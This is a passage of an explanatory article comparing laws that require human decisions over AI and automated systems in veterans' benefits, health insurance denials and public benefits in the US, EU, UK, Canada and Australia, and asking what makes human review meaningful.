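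The amendment has no penalty of its own. The GAO generally treats spending that violates a condition in a funding law as a breach of the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. The agency must report such a breach, and the employees responsible can face discipline. The veteran would get no direct remedy, because the amendment neither cancels a decision made by AI nor entitles her to a new one.

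The House never voted on Gosar's amendment. It took up only amendments printed in a committee report (Congressional Record, 2026), and the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8469*, which lists all 51 of them, does not include his. The list also omits two other AI amendments, Carson's proposal for bias reviews and a proposal by James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, that VA report on employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The Carson and Walkinshaw amendments that are listed concern medical research and indoor air quality.

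The House passed the bill on May 15, 2026, by 400 votes to 15, according to Ripon Advance's *Calvert provisions included in military funding bill support VA improvements*. It was still not law in early December. A stopgap act funded federal agencies until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee had released its own version of the VA bill in November. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel Issues $173B FY27 Military Construction-VA Bill* (2026) mentions a ban on certain Chinese technology in that version but no limit on AI in claims decisions. Gosar's rule had no obvious way to become law, though the summary could have left out a short clause and negotiators could still add one.

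### Federal bills on insurers' refusals

The Doctors Not AI Act, introduced on September 1, 2026, would let insurers use AI to help process claims but not to make or issue "harmful determinations involving medical judgment", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Landsman. Software could apparently still approve care, but the licensed professional who issues a denial would have to review the patient's circumstances independently.

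The bill's disclosure rules may matter as much as its rule on who decides. An insurer that used AI would have to say so in the administrative record, the file a later reviewer or court would examine. The Office of Rep. Tom Barrett adds that the patient would receive the AI-generated information used in the decision. A patient who saw that the software had missed an X-ray would know what to contest. Neither office describes a penalty for insurers that break the rules, and no vote on the bill has been reported.

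A narrower bill concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many people receive their Medicare benefits. The Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act, introduced in July 2026, would require a physician to approve every AI-assisted denial. The physician would also have to attest that they used independent medical judgment and that AI did not generate or dictate the denial, according to LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Federal officials could examine algorithms, internal policies and how often appeals overturn denials. The bill went to two House committees.

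An attestation gives an investigator a definite statement to test. It would expose a physician who never opened the file, but it would be less effective against one who skimmed it, found the software's reasoning plausible and honestly believed the judgment was her own.

Both bills are written on the assumption that the professional is free to disagree with the software. A separate proposal in the U.S. Congress, the Right to Override Act of October 2025, is meant to protect that freedom by barring employers from punishing health professionals who override AI. Without such protection, an insurer could comply with a human-decision rule and still get the refusals it wanted by dismissing reviewers who approved too much.

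### State health insurance laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has been the main model for other states. It applies to utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary. Vermont legislators copied it closely in the first draft of their bill, H.814. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) prints that draft beside the version that passed.

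The copied rule has two parts. The first regulates the software, which must use the patient's own history and circumstances, must not rely solely on data about a group, and must not "supplant" a health care provider's decision. The second reserves decisions about medical necessity for people. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide what is medically necessary, and must review the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the particular circumstances to do so.

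The two parts are hard to reconcile, because one regulates how software "bases its determination" and the other allows only a person to make a determination. Read literally, the restriction to a person covers findings that care *is* necessary, so even approvals would need a clinician. But California's version refers to an older provision about who may deny or change a request, which suggests that insurers may still automate approvals. Vermont's draft lacked that reference and would have left more room for dispute.

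Vermont then dropped the rule. The governor signed the act on May 18, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *Vermont House Bill 814*. The act instead requires an advisory council to report by January 15, 2027, on possible changes to the law, including regulation of AI in utilization review. It does not require a person to make any coverage decision, although the bill as introduced did.

The laws that Texas, Arizona, Nebraska and Maryland passed in 2025 each word the rule differently. Texas went furthest with SB 815, which forbids a utilization review agent (the person or company that reviews requests for an insurer) from using an automated decision system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that the law permits software for administrative support and fraud detection, and lets the state insurance commissioner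 inspect the tools.

Arizona's legislators started with a bill about AI, but the final bill, HB 2175, does not mention it. The bill requires an insurer's medical director, its senior physician, to individually review any denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, 2026). This wording avoids any argument over whether a tool counts as AI. It also covers a director who signs whatever a nurse or an outside contractor recommends.

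Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits using AI as the sole basis for decisions to deny, delay or modify care. It also requires insurers to disclose their use of AI in utilization review.

Maryland's HB 820 is harder to classify because the published summaries describe it differently. The American Medical Association says insurers must make sure that software uses the patient's own records and does not replace a provider's judgment. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, groups the law with Nebraska's as a ban on decisions based solely on AI. An insurer could satisfy Nebraska's wording by adding almost any second reason, but to meet the duty the association describes, someone would have to actually exercise clinical judgment. Maryland insurers must also report to the state's insurance commissioner every quarter whether they used AI in adverse decisions, so the state should at least learn how common the practice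 is.

In March 2026, Indiana acted on "downcoding," in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed, such as a short office visit in place of a long one. HB 1271 bars insurers from using an automated process to downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's record. Downcoding happens after treatment, so the doctor or hospital bears the immediate loss, and patients may never notice.

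| Text | Act it bars | Approvals too? | Who must decide | What AI may do | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosar's amendment (never reached a vote) | A final VA disability determination "using" AI | Yes | A person, with no stated qualification | Unclear, as it has no exception for support | Breach of federal spending law |
| Doctors Not AI Act (introduced) | Harmful AI determinations involving medical judgment | Apparently not | A licensed professional with appropriate expertise | Help to process claims | No penalty in the sponsors' summaries |
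| California SB 1120 | Software denying, delaying or modifying care | Probably not | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Contribute without supplanting the provider's decision | Fines; a wilful breach can be a crime |
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system making an adverse determination "wholly or partly" | No | By implication, a person | Administrative support and fraud detection | Inspection and the regulator's general sanctions |
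| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical-necessity denial without individual review | No | The medical director | Recommend, if the director does not rely on that alone | The regulator's general powers |
| Nebraska LB 77 | A denial, delay or change based solely on AI | No | The AI clause names nobody | Anything short of being the sole basis | The regulator's general powers |
| Maryland HB 820 | Software replacing a provider's judgment | No | A health care provider | Contribute, using the patient's own records | The regulator's general powers |

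The verbs in the second column have practical effects. The California and Nebraska rules cover delay as well as denial, so a patient in either state can argue that an insurer has broken the law if software alone moves a request into a queue that nobody opens for three weeks. The Texas rule concerns a determination that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, which a request waiting in a queue has not yet received.

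More laws may follow, though most such bills fail. Crowell & Moring reported pending bills in Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland in May 2026. According to the American Medical Association, state legislators had introduced more than 250 bills on AI in health care by August 2025 and enacted only a small fraction of them.

### One denial under three laws

Suppose Robert Hale's sister, Ellen, is 58 and has private insurance that state law governs. Her surgeon asks for approval for a knee arthroscopy. The insurer's software reads the request, finds osteoarthritis and no mention of locking, and recommends denial. The insurer's medical director, Dr. Reed, opens the file, reads the surgeon's notes and the imaging report, agrees with the recommendation and signs the denial.

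This denial is lawful in Arizona because Reed reviewed the case individually and had his own reasons, and the law does not forbid him to agree with a recommendation. It is also lawful in Nebraska, because his reading of the notes gave the insurer a basis besides the algorithm.

In Texas the denial may be unlawful. Reed signed it, but the software recommended it, so the software arguably "partly" made the adverse determination. The statute's definitions support this reading because they count an algorithm as an automated decision system even if it only suggests or recommends a conclusion. The insurer would reply that the software only recommended the denial and Reed alone made the determination. But if that is right, it is hard to see what "partly" adds. Until a court or the Texas regulator settles the point, a cautious insurer would not show its doctors a recommendation to deny.

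Now suppose Reed signs without opening the file. In Arizona the denial becomes unlawful, because he relied solely on a recommendation. In Texas the case against the denial gets even stronger, because the software supplied all the reasoning. In Nebraska the outcome becomes uncertain, because the sole-basis clause does not specify what a reviewer must do before his agreement counts as a basis. Ellen's lawyer would say the algorithm was the only basis for the decision, and the insurer would reply that a physician with the power to refuse signed it.

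| | Texas | Arizona | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed reads the file and agrees | Possibly unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Reed signs without reading | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Disputed |

This comparison covers only the three clauses described here, and each state has other rules on who may refuse care. Of the three, Arizona's wording best fits the sponsors' stated concern, because the result depends on whether a doctor actually exercised judgment. That is hard to prove, however. Reed's signature looks the same in both versions, so an investigator would need other evidence of what he read.

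The Texas approach partly avoids that difficulty, because an inspector can check whether the software recommends denials. But an insurer could program its software to approve the strong requests and send the rest to Reed without comment. He would soon learn that any file he received was one the software had not approved. The Texas wording may push insurers towards this design, which removes the written recommendation but keeps much of its influence.

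The rule could also exclude useful help. A good program might find that Ellen had already had the same operation twice without improvement, which Reed would want to know. The insurer can call this administrative support if the program only retrieves the earlier records, but a program that adds that the history weighs against a third operation has arguably begun to make the decision.

### Employer plans and Medicare

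State insurance laws do not protect everyone with private coverage. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, a 1974 federal law, largely prevents states from regulating these self-funded plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance. If Ellen were covered by a self-funded plan, neither the Texas nor the Arizona rule would ordinarily protect her.

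Federal rules give people in such plans a human reviewer only on appeal. The Labor Department requires that this reviewer be neither the person who made the original denial nor that person's subordinate. The reviewer may not defer to the original decision and must consult a suitably trained health professional if the denial was based on medical judgment. These rules do not help a patient who does not appeal. The Doctors Not AI Act would presumably matter most here, if its final text covers these plans.

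Medicare Advantage plans also fall largely outside state regulation. Two federal regulations mainly govern their coverage decisions, and neither mentions AI. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan must base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the individual's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), if the plan expects to refuse a request wholly or partly on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review it before the plan issues the decision, but approvals don't require this review.

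In February 2024, CMS issued guidance on how the first regulation applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision, but it must still base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, if a program predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility after a fall, the plan may not end coverage on day 15 because of that prediction alone and must look at the patient's actual condition.

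These regulations resemble Arizona's law more than Texas's, because they concern the evidence and the reviewer and let the plan choose its tools. They require a professional to "review" the expected denial, a looser word than "make" that leaves unclear how much of the file the professional must read. The attestation in the Protecting Patients from Automated Denials Act would narrow this gap.

In late 2024, CMS proposed adding a provision about AI to the 2026 rules for Medicare Advantage. It would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. The provision prohibited discrimination, which made it closer to Carson's amendment than to Gosar's, and it would not have reserved any decision for a person. CMS left it out of the final rule in April 2025 but said it might return to the subject.

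Robert Hale has original Medicare, which the government runs directly, so the Medicare Advantage regulations do not cover his request under WISeR. The promise that a clinician will decide every non-affirmation comes from the pilot's terms, which CMS can revise more easily than a regulation.

### Public benefits

New York came closest to a general rule requiring human review in state benefits. The New York State Legislature's *LOADinG Act* (2024) barred state agencies from using an automated decision-making system to deliver public assistance unless the system was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". The act covered software that supported or replaced human decisions, whether it used predefined rules or machine learning. It would have covered a program like Michigan's MiDAS.

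The act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control by people who understood the system's risks and limits, had training in its use, and had authority to change its decisions. This is one of the fuller definitions in American legislation, but it did not require the reviewer to have enough time or to see the evidence behind a case. It also called for review of the decision-making process, so an agency could have argued that supervising the system and checking a sample of cases was enough.

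The benefits clause also excluded federal programmes that the state administers, which seems to rule out food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Another clause covered systems with a material effect on anyone's rights or welfare, and it might still have applied to these programmes.

An agency would also have had to test each system for accuracy and bias at least every two years, publish the results, and stop using any system that produced biased outcomes. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543* shows that the governor signed the act on December 21, 2024. These duties were not to begin until a year later.

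On February 14, 2025, New York's governor signed an amending act that removed the duty to provide meaningful human review. The New York State Legislature marked deletions with brackets, and the brackets enclose that duty, the definition of meaningful human review and the definition of a public assistance benefit. The newsletter Byte Back also reported that the act removed human review, along with the impact assessments. New York State United Teachers (2025), a union, gave a conflicting account that June, writing that the February law required "continued operational human review" of AI systems.

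The provisions that replaced these mostly concern disclosure and jobs. State agencies must publish a list of the automated tools they use for employment decisions such as hiring and promotion, and the state must keep a public inventory of AI systems that affect the public. The inventory excludes "basic automation" and simple if-then rules, so it might omit a crude fixed-rule system that cut off benefits.

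One surviving protection could still keep people in benefit decisions. The act bars agencies from using AI in ways that transfer their employees' current duties to an AI system. Handing AI an eligibility decision that a caseworker now makes would seem to break this rule. But the rule protects public employees and does not entitle applicants to a caseworker's decision. The original act also protected duties that employees might ordinarily perform in the future, but the amendment dropped that provision. The remaining protection expires on July 1, 2028.

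In December 2025 New York approved a second act that extended rules on automated decisions to local government, schools and public universities, according to BillTrack50. A follow-up bill from the New York State Legislature would narrow the act in the same way, so that it only requires disclosing employment tools and protecting staff.

Older federal rules reserve some benefit decisions for public employees, though they were written with patronage and private contractors in mind. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food, the state employees who certify households must work under a merit system, which means they are hired on their qualifications. Volunteers and other outsiders may not conduct the eligibility interviews or certify applicants. In Medicaid, a state agency may delegate eligibility decisions only to government bodies with merit-based staff.

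A rule that gives the decision to public employees does not necessarily require one of them to look at each case. Federal Medicaid rules require states to renew a person's coverage from electronic data when they can, without asking for any paperwork, and in some states software can complete these renewals without a caseworker. If the data do not confirm that the person still qualifies, the state must ask for information before it ends coverage. SNAP normally requires an interview, so applicants have more contact with a person.

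For federal agencies, including VA, the closest thing to a general standard is memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety, which can include decisions about access to government benefits. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees or signs off on the decision. VA's summary sheets might qualify if raters based decisions on them without going back to the records.

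An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memo does not require a person to make the original decision. A senior official can waive some of the requirements, and a veteran cannot enforce them in court. But an agency that neither complies nor obtains a waiver is supposed to stop using the system, which is a stronger sanction than most of the state laws provide.

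### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national policy on AI and regards many state laws as obstacles to it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December the president issued an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. In the same order, he threatened some of the affected states' broadband funding and asked advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

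An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the insurance laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 gives them some protection in court, because it generally prevents a federal statute from displacing state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically concerns insurance. A law like Arizona's would be especially hard to attack as AI regulation, since it also applies to a doctor who copies a colleague's recommendation.

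Congress could still displace these laws by passing a statute that expressly does so. The order proposed that such a statute spare certain kinds of state law, including rules on a state government's own use of AI, which would protect what remains of New York's act. The order named no similar exception for health insurance, so whether the Texas and California rules survived would depend on how Congress drafted the statute.

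## How do other countries draw the line?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada each have a general rule on automated decisions about individuals, which the United States lacks. Germany, an EU member, adds its own rules for public authorities. Australia began work on a general law after Robodebt, but in the meantime it introduced an aged-care system in which software sets each person's funding at a level the trained assessor cannot change.

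Suppose Dana Cole applies for a higher rate of a similar disability benefit in each country, and software classifies her as ineligible based on her file. The agency might send the refusal without anyone looking at it, or an official might sign it without opening the file.

### The European Union

The European right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A right sounds like something a person has to claim. But the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

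Of the three exceptions (contract, explicit consent and legal authorisation), a benefits agency will usually need legal authorisation, which must come with suitable safeguards, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* explains. Cole has no contract with the agency, and she could hardly consent freely to a condition set by the office that controls her income. Her blood pressure readings are also health data, so without her consent the agency would need a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A refusal that no person reviewed would therefore be unlawful unless legislation allowed it.

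The official who signs without reading is a harder case, because a person did take part. The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's, according to TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. But the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court accepted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

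The Court also worried about a gap in protection, which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes. Someone subject to an automated decision is entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for that information, and the bank had the score but probably did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under this reasoning, the signature in Cole's case matters less than how often officials depart from the software's recommendations. If they refuse an increase in 98 of every 100 cases where the software recommends refusal, the recommendation starts to look like the decision. But a careful official who read every file would also agree 98 times in 100 if the software were right that often, so the agreement rate alone does not show whether officials read the files. The judgment also did not settle whether a gap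 in protection exists when one agency holds both the software and the file, and an agency could argue that none does because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies.

A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned how much explanation a person can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the credit agency must explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used the customer's data to reach the result. Describing how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but handing over the formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

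Such an explanation could help Cole a good deal. If the agency told her that the software had found two blood pressure readings and would have granted the increase if it had found a third high one, she would know at once that a reading was missing.

The EU's 2024 AI Act mainly regulates how developers design AI and how agencies staff it. It classes AI as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong) and reverse the output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person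 to decide each claim, so an agency could comply by having staff monitor the system and step in when something looked wrong. The GDPR would still limit what the system could decide alone.

These duties do not apply to certain AI that only carries out a preparatory task. That exemption might cover a summary of Cole's file, unless the summary evaluates her health or other personal characteristics. According to its preamble, the act also does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to those systems, because a decision can be fully automated whether the program follows fixed rules or learns from data.

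The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In May 2026, member states confirmed a deal to amend the act, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect in July and delayed the duties for benefit systems until December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As first adopted, the act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

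Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The European Parliament must also agree, and by early December neither version had become law.

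### Germany

Since Article 22 allows automation that national law authorises, each EU country can set its own limits. Germany's general rule for public authorities, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, lets software issue an official decision by itself only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. An authority has discretion if it may choose between several lawful results, such as whether to waive a fee, and a person must make that choice.

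Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code sets a looser rule for social benefits. Software may issue the decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied, even if the program would not have picked them up. German tax law has a similar rule. Tax returns include a field for anything the taxpayer thinks needs individual attention, and filling it in is a reason for an official to deal with the return. With a field like that, Cole could write that her blood pressure drug makes her dizzy, and someone would have to read it.

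If she wrote nothing unusual, a refusal that no person reviewed could be lawful in Germany, subject to the GDPR's conditions on health data. Even the stricter general rule might allow it if a statute did. German authorities rate disability in steps of ten, as VA does. The courts generally treat the rating as having a correct answer that they can fully check, so it involves no discretion in the legal sense, however much medical judgment it takes.

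A legislature can also remove discretion from a decision by replacing human judgment with a formula. The decision then qualifies for automation, even if the formula is poor.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". If an official signed Cole's refusal without opening the file, the agency would have trouble showing that this involvement was meaningful, so the decision would probably count as solely automated. European regulators had long read the old wording in much the same way, but the UK has now written the test into statute. Ministers can still specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful.

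The UK act lets organisations automate more decisions. The earlier law barred a company from letting software make a significant decision alone unless one of the three exceptions applied. Now the company can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and have a human intervene. For example, an energy company could let software refuse a hardship discount based on a customer's payment record, without asking for consent or showing that a contract required it, and the customer could then have a human review the refusal.

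Cole would notice little difference, because the act keeps tighter conditions for health data. Without her explicit consent, software could refuse her claim on its own only if there were a substantial public interest and the law required or authorised the decision. A contract could replace the legal authority, but Cole has no contract. For many British benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 already provides that authority by allowing a computer to make decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation. A government that wanted to automate refusals of disability benefits would therefore mainly have to establish the public interest and provide the safeguards.

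### Canada

In Canada, whether a human must make the decision depends on how much harm the system could do. Under the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make or support decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The answers produce a percentage score, and each quarter of the scale is a level, from Level I (slight, easily reversed effects) to Level IV (very serious, irreversible effects).

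At Levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. A system that can leave disabled people without income for months might well reach Level III. If it did, the department could not send Cole a refusal that nobody had looked at. It is less clear whether an official could sign the refusal without reading it, because the directive does not specify what an official must do to make the final decision.

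The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and it may cut its score by 15% if it has taken enough precautions, such as consulting experts and checking data for bias. A system that scores 55% then drops from Level III to Level II, where it no longer needs a person to make the decision. The reduction has some logic, since a well-tested system is less likely to be wrong, but it also means that a department can remove the requirement for a human decision-maker through its own answers.

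The level applies to the whole system, so Cole could not argue that her own circumstances were serious enough to require a human decision. The directive is an instruction to federal departments, not a statute. It covers Canada's veterans' benefits but not the provinces' health insurance.

### Australia

Australia's Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The government consulted on how to regulate such decisions. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, welcomed the consultation in his submission, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), and wrote that well-designed automation could improve public services. One reform that did pass, a December 2024 amendment to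 the Privacy Act, is much narrower. From December 10, 2026, it requires organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make, but it does not entitle anyone to a human decision.

Meanwhile, Australia put a new automated system at the centre of aged care. Support at Home, which began in November 2025, pays for services that help older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another decides how urgently the person needs help. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of a single level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*

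Assessors cannot change the result, even when they consider it clinically wrong. The Ombudsman confirmed in October 2026 that the law gives them no authority to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Official guidance from May 2025 had allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025). Yet a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove the override dated from the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. If both dates are right, the government had already decided to remove the override when the guidance was issued.

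The government's main defence is that people still supply the information. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes the minister, Sam Rae, telling Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it. That is true, and a carelessly recorded answer can change someone's funding. But assessors can't change a result they think is wrong. If an assessor sees that a man of 84 is unsafe alone at night, that affects his result only if one of the questions captures it.

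Rae also argues that the system is faster and fairer. He told an interviewer in March 2026 that waits for an assessment had fallen from as long as ten months to under one, and that only 800 of more than 180,000 people assessed had asked for a review (HelloCare, 2026). That rate of about 0.4% does not measure how often the system is wrong, because many frail people will not contest a decision, especially if they cannot see how the software reached it. The faster assessments do not depend on the ban, because the assessor has already gathered the facts and would only need to record a different level and a reason.

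The better argument for the ban is that funding is limited, and the health department says standard assessments share it out consistently. Assessors who could override the results might differ from one another, as American disability judges do, and every increase they granted would leave less for people still waiting. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. But the department could limit the inconsistency by requiring written reasons for each override and checking assessors who used the power unusually often.

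Consistency is also worth less if the formula is wrong, and there is little evidence that it is right. Experts estimated how much support different answers implied, but no published study shows that the funding levels match the services people turn out to need, according to the Hindustan Times article. Rintoul reported in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials admitted they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. His own investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody has established how often the tool is wrong.

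The department has made one practical change, which lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics call this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. It helps if an assessor ticked the wrong box. But if every answer is accurate and the level is still too low, the assessor can raise it only by recording something less accurate. A rule against overrides then gives a conscientious assessor a reason to falsify the record, and the department loses information it needs to find faults in the formula.

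The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two Robodebt recommendations, one on explanations and review and the other on independent monitoring. He asked for a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The opposition had already introduced a bill in June to restore the override, and a Senate committee called for the same change in November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The government has so far only noted the Ombudsman's recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

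The department insists the tool is not AI because it follows rules set out in legislation. A law limited to AI might not cover it, and Germany's general rule could even allow it, because the legislation leaves no discretion. Under the British test, the assessor's visit would probably not count as meaningful involvement in the decision, because she has no say in the result. If Cole's claim went through a system like this, an official could read her whole file, conclude that the software was wrong, and still have to send the refusal.

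## What makes a human decision meaningful?

A human decision is meaningful when the person making it could have reached a different result if the case had called for one. Suppose the scans in Robert Hale's file showed a loose fragment in his knee, which should change the decision. If the reviewer would then approve his operation, the decision depends on her. If she would sign the same refusal whatever the scans showed, the software has in effect decided, even if its answer is right.

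To pass this test, she must be able to notice the fragment, which requires competence, access to the underlying record and enough time. She must also be able to act on what she finds, which requires authority to depart from the software's output and freedom from penalties for doing so. She must decide before the refusal takes effect. She should also give reasons specific to the case, partly because writing them makes her examine it.

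### Noticing a mistake

Competence means understanding both the subject and the tool. A dermatologist is a licensed physician but may not know why a knee that locks differs from an ordinary arthritic one. A knee surgeon would know, but could still err by assuming that the software had analyzed the scans when it had analyzed only the notes. Likewise, Dana Cole's rater has to know VA's rules on blood pressure and that the summary sheet leaves out some sources.

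None of this knowledge helps a reviewer who sees only the summary. The VA rater who granted an increase based on two blood pressure readings could have found the third in the treatment records. Hale's reviewer has only what the surgeon's office sent, so he or she also needs to be able to ask for a missing scan.

The best-known example of human review with too little time involves PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system at the insurer Cigna. It compared the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two did not match under Cigna's coverage rules. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the doctors had denied about 300,000 payment requests this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

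At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. One full-time doctor works roughly 350 hours in two months, so all the denials together took less than a third of one doctor's time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 71 doctors over the same two months.

The average could include some careful reviews, but not many. If the doctors had spent five minutes each on just 1,000 of the claims, that would have taken 83 of the 100 hours and left about 0.2 seconds for each of the others. One former Cigna doctor described the same pace to ProPublica, saying it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

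Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. The timing matters because a patient who has already had a blood test faces a bill rather than an untreated illness. But calling the tool simple doesn't help the company much. No doctor needs to sign the result if comparing two codes is clerical work, but a finding that this patient did not need the test requires somebody to look at the patient's records, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

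The time a reviewer needs depends on the file. Three minutes may be enough for a blood pressure claim with a dozen readings, but it allows less than half a second per page for a 400-page medical history.

### Acting on it

A reviewer who finds a mistake needs the authority to correct it, which Australia's aged-care assessors lack. That authority can have limits. Cole's rater has to follow VA's rating rules and cannot award a higher percentage out of sympathy, but she must be free to reject an output that is wrong about the rules or the facts.

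A reviewer's authority to overrule software is less meaningful if using it can hurt her at work. An employer could dismiss people who disagree with the software too often, but an ordinary quota can have much the same effect. Suppose a reviewer has to finish 60 files in an eight-hour day. Agreeing with the software takes five minutes, while disagreeing takes 25 because she has to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Agreeing with everything would take 300 of her 480 minutes, which leaves time for nine disagreements at 20 extra minutes each. If she finds the software wrong in 12 files, she must either miss her quota or sign three decisions she believes are wrong, even though no manager has told her to agree with the software.

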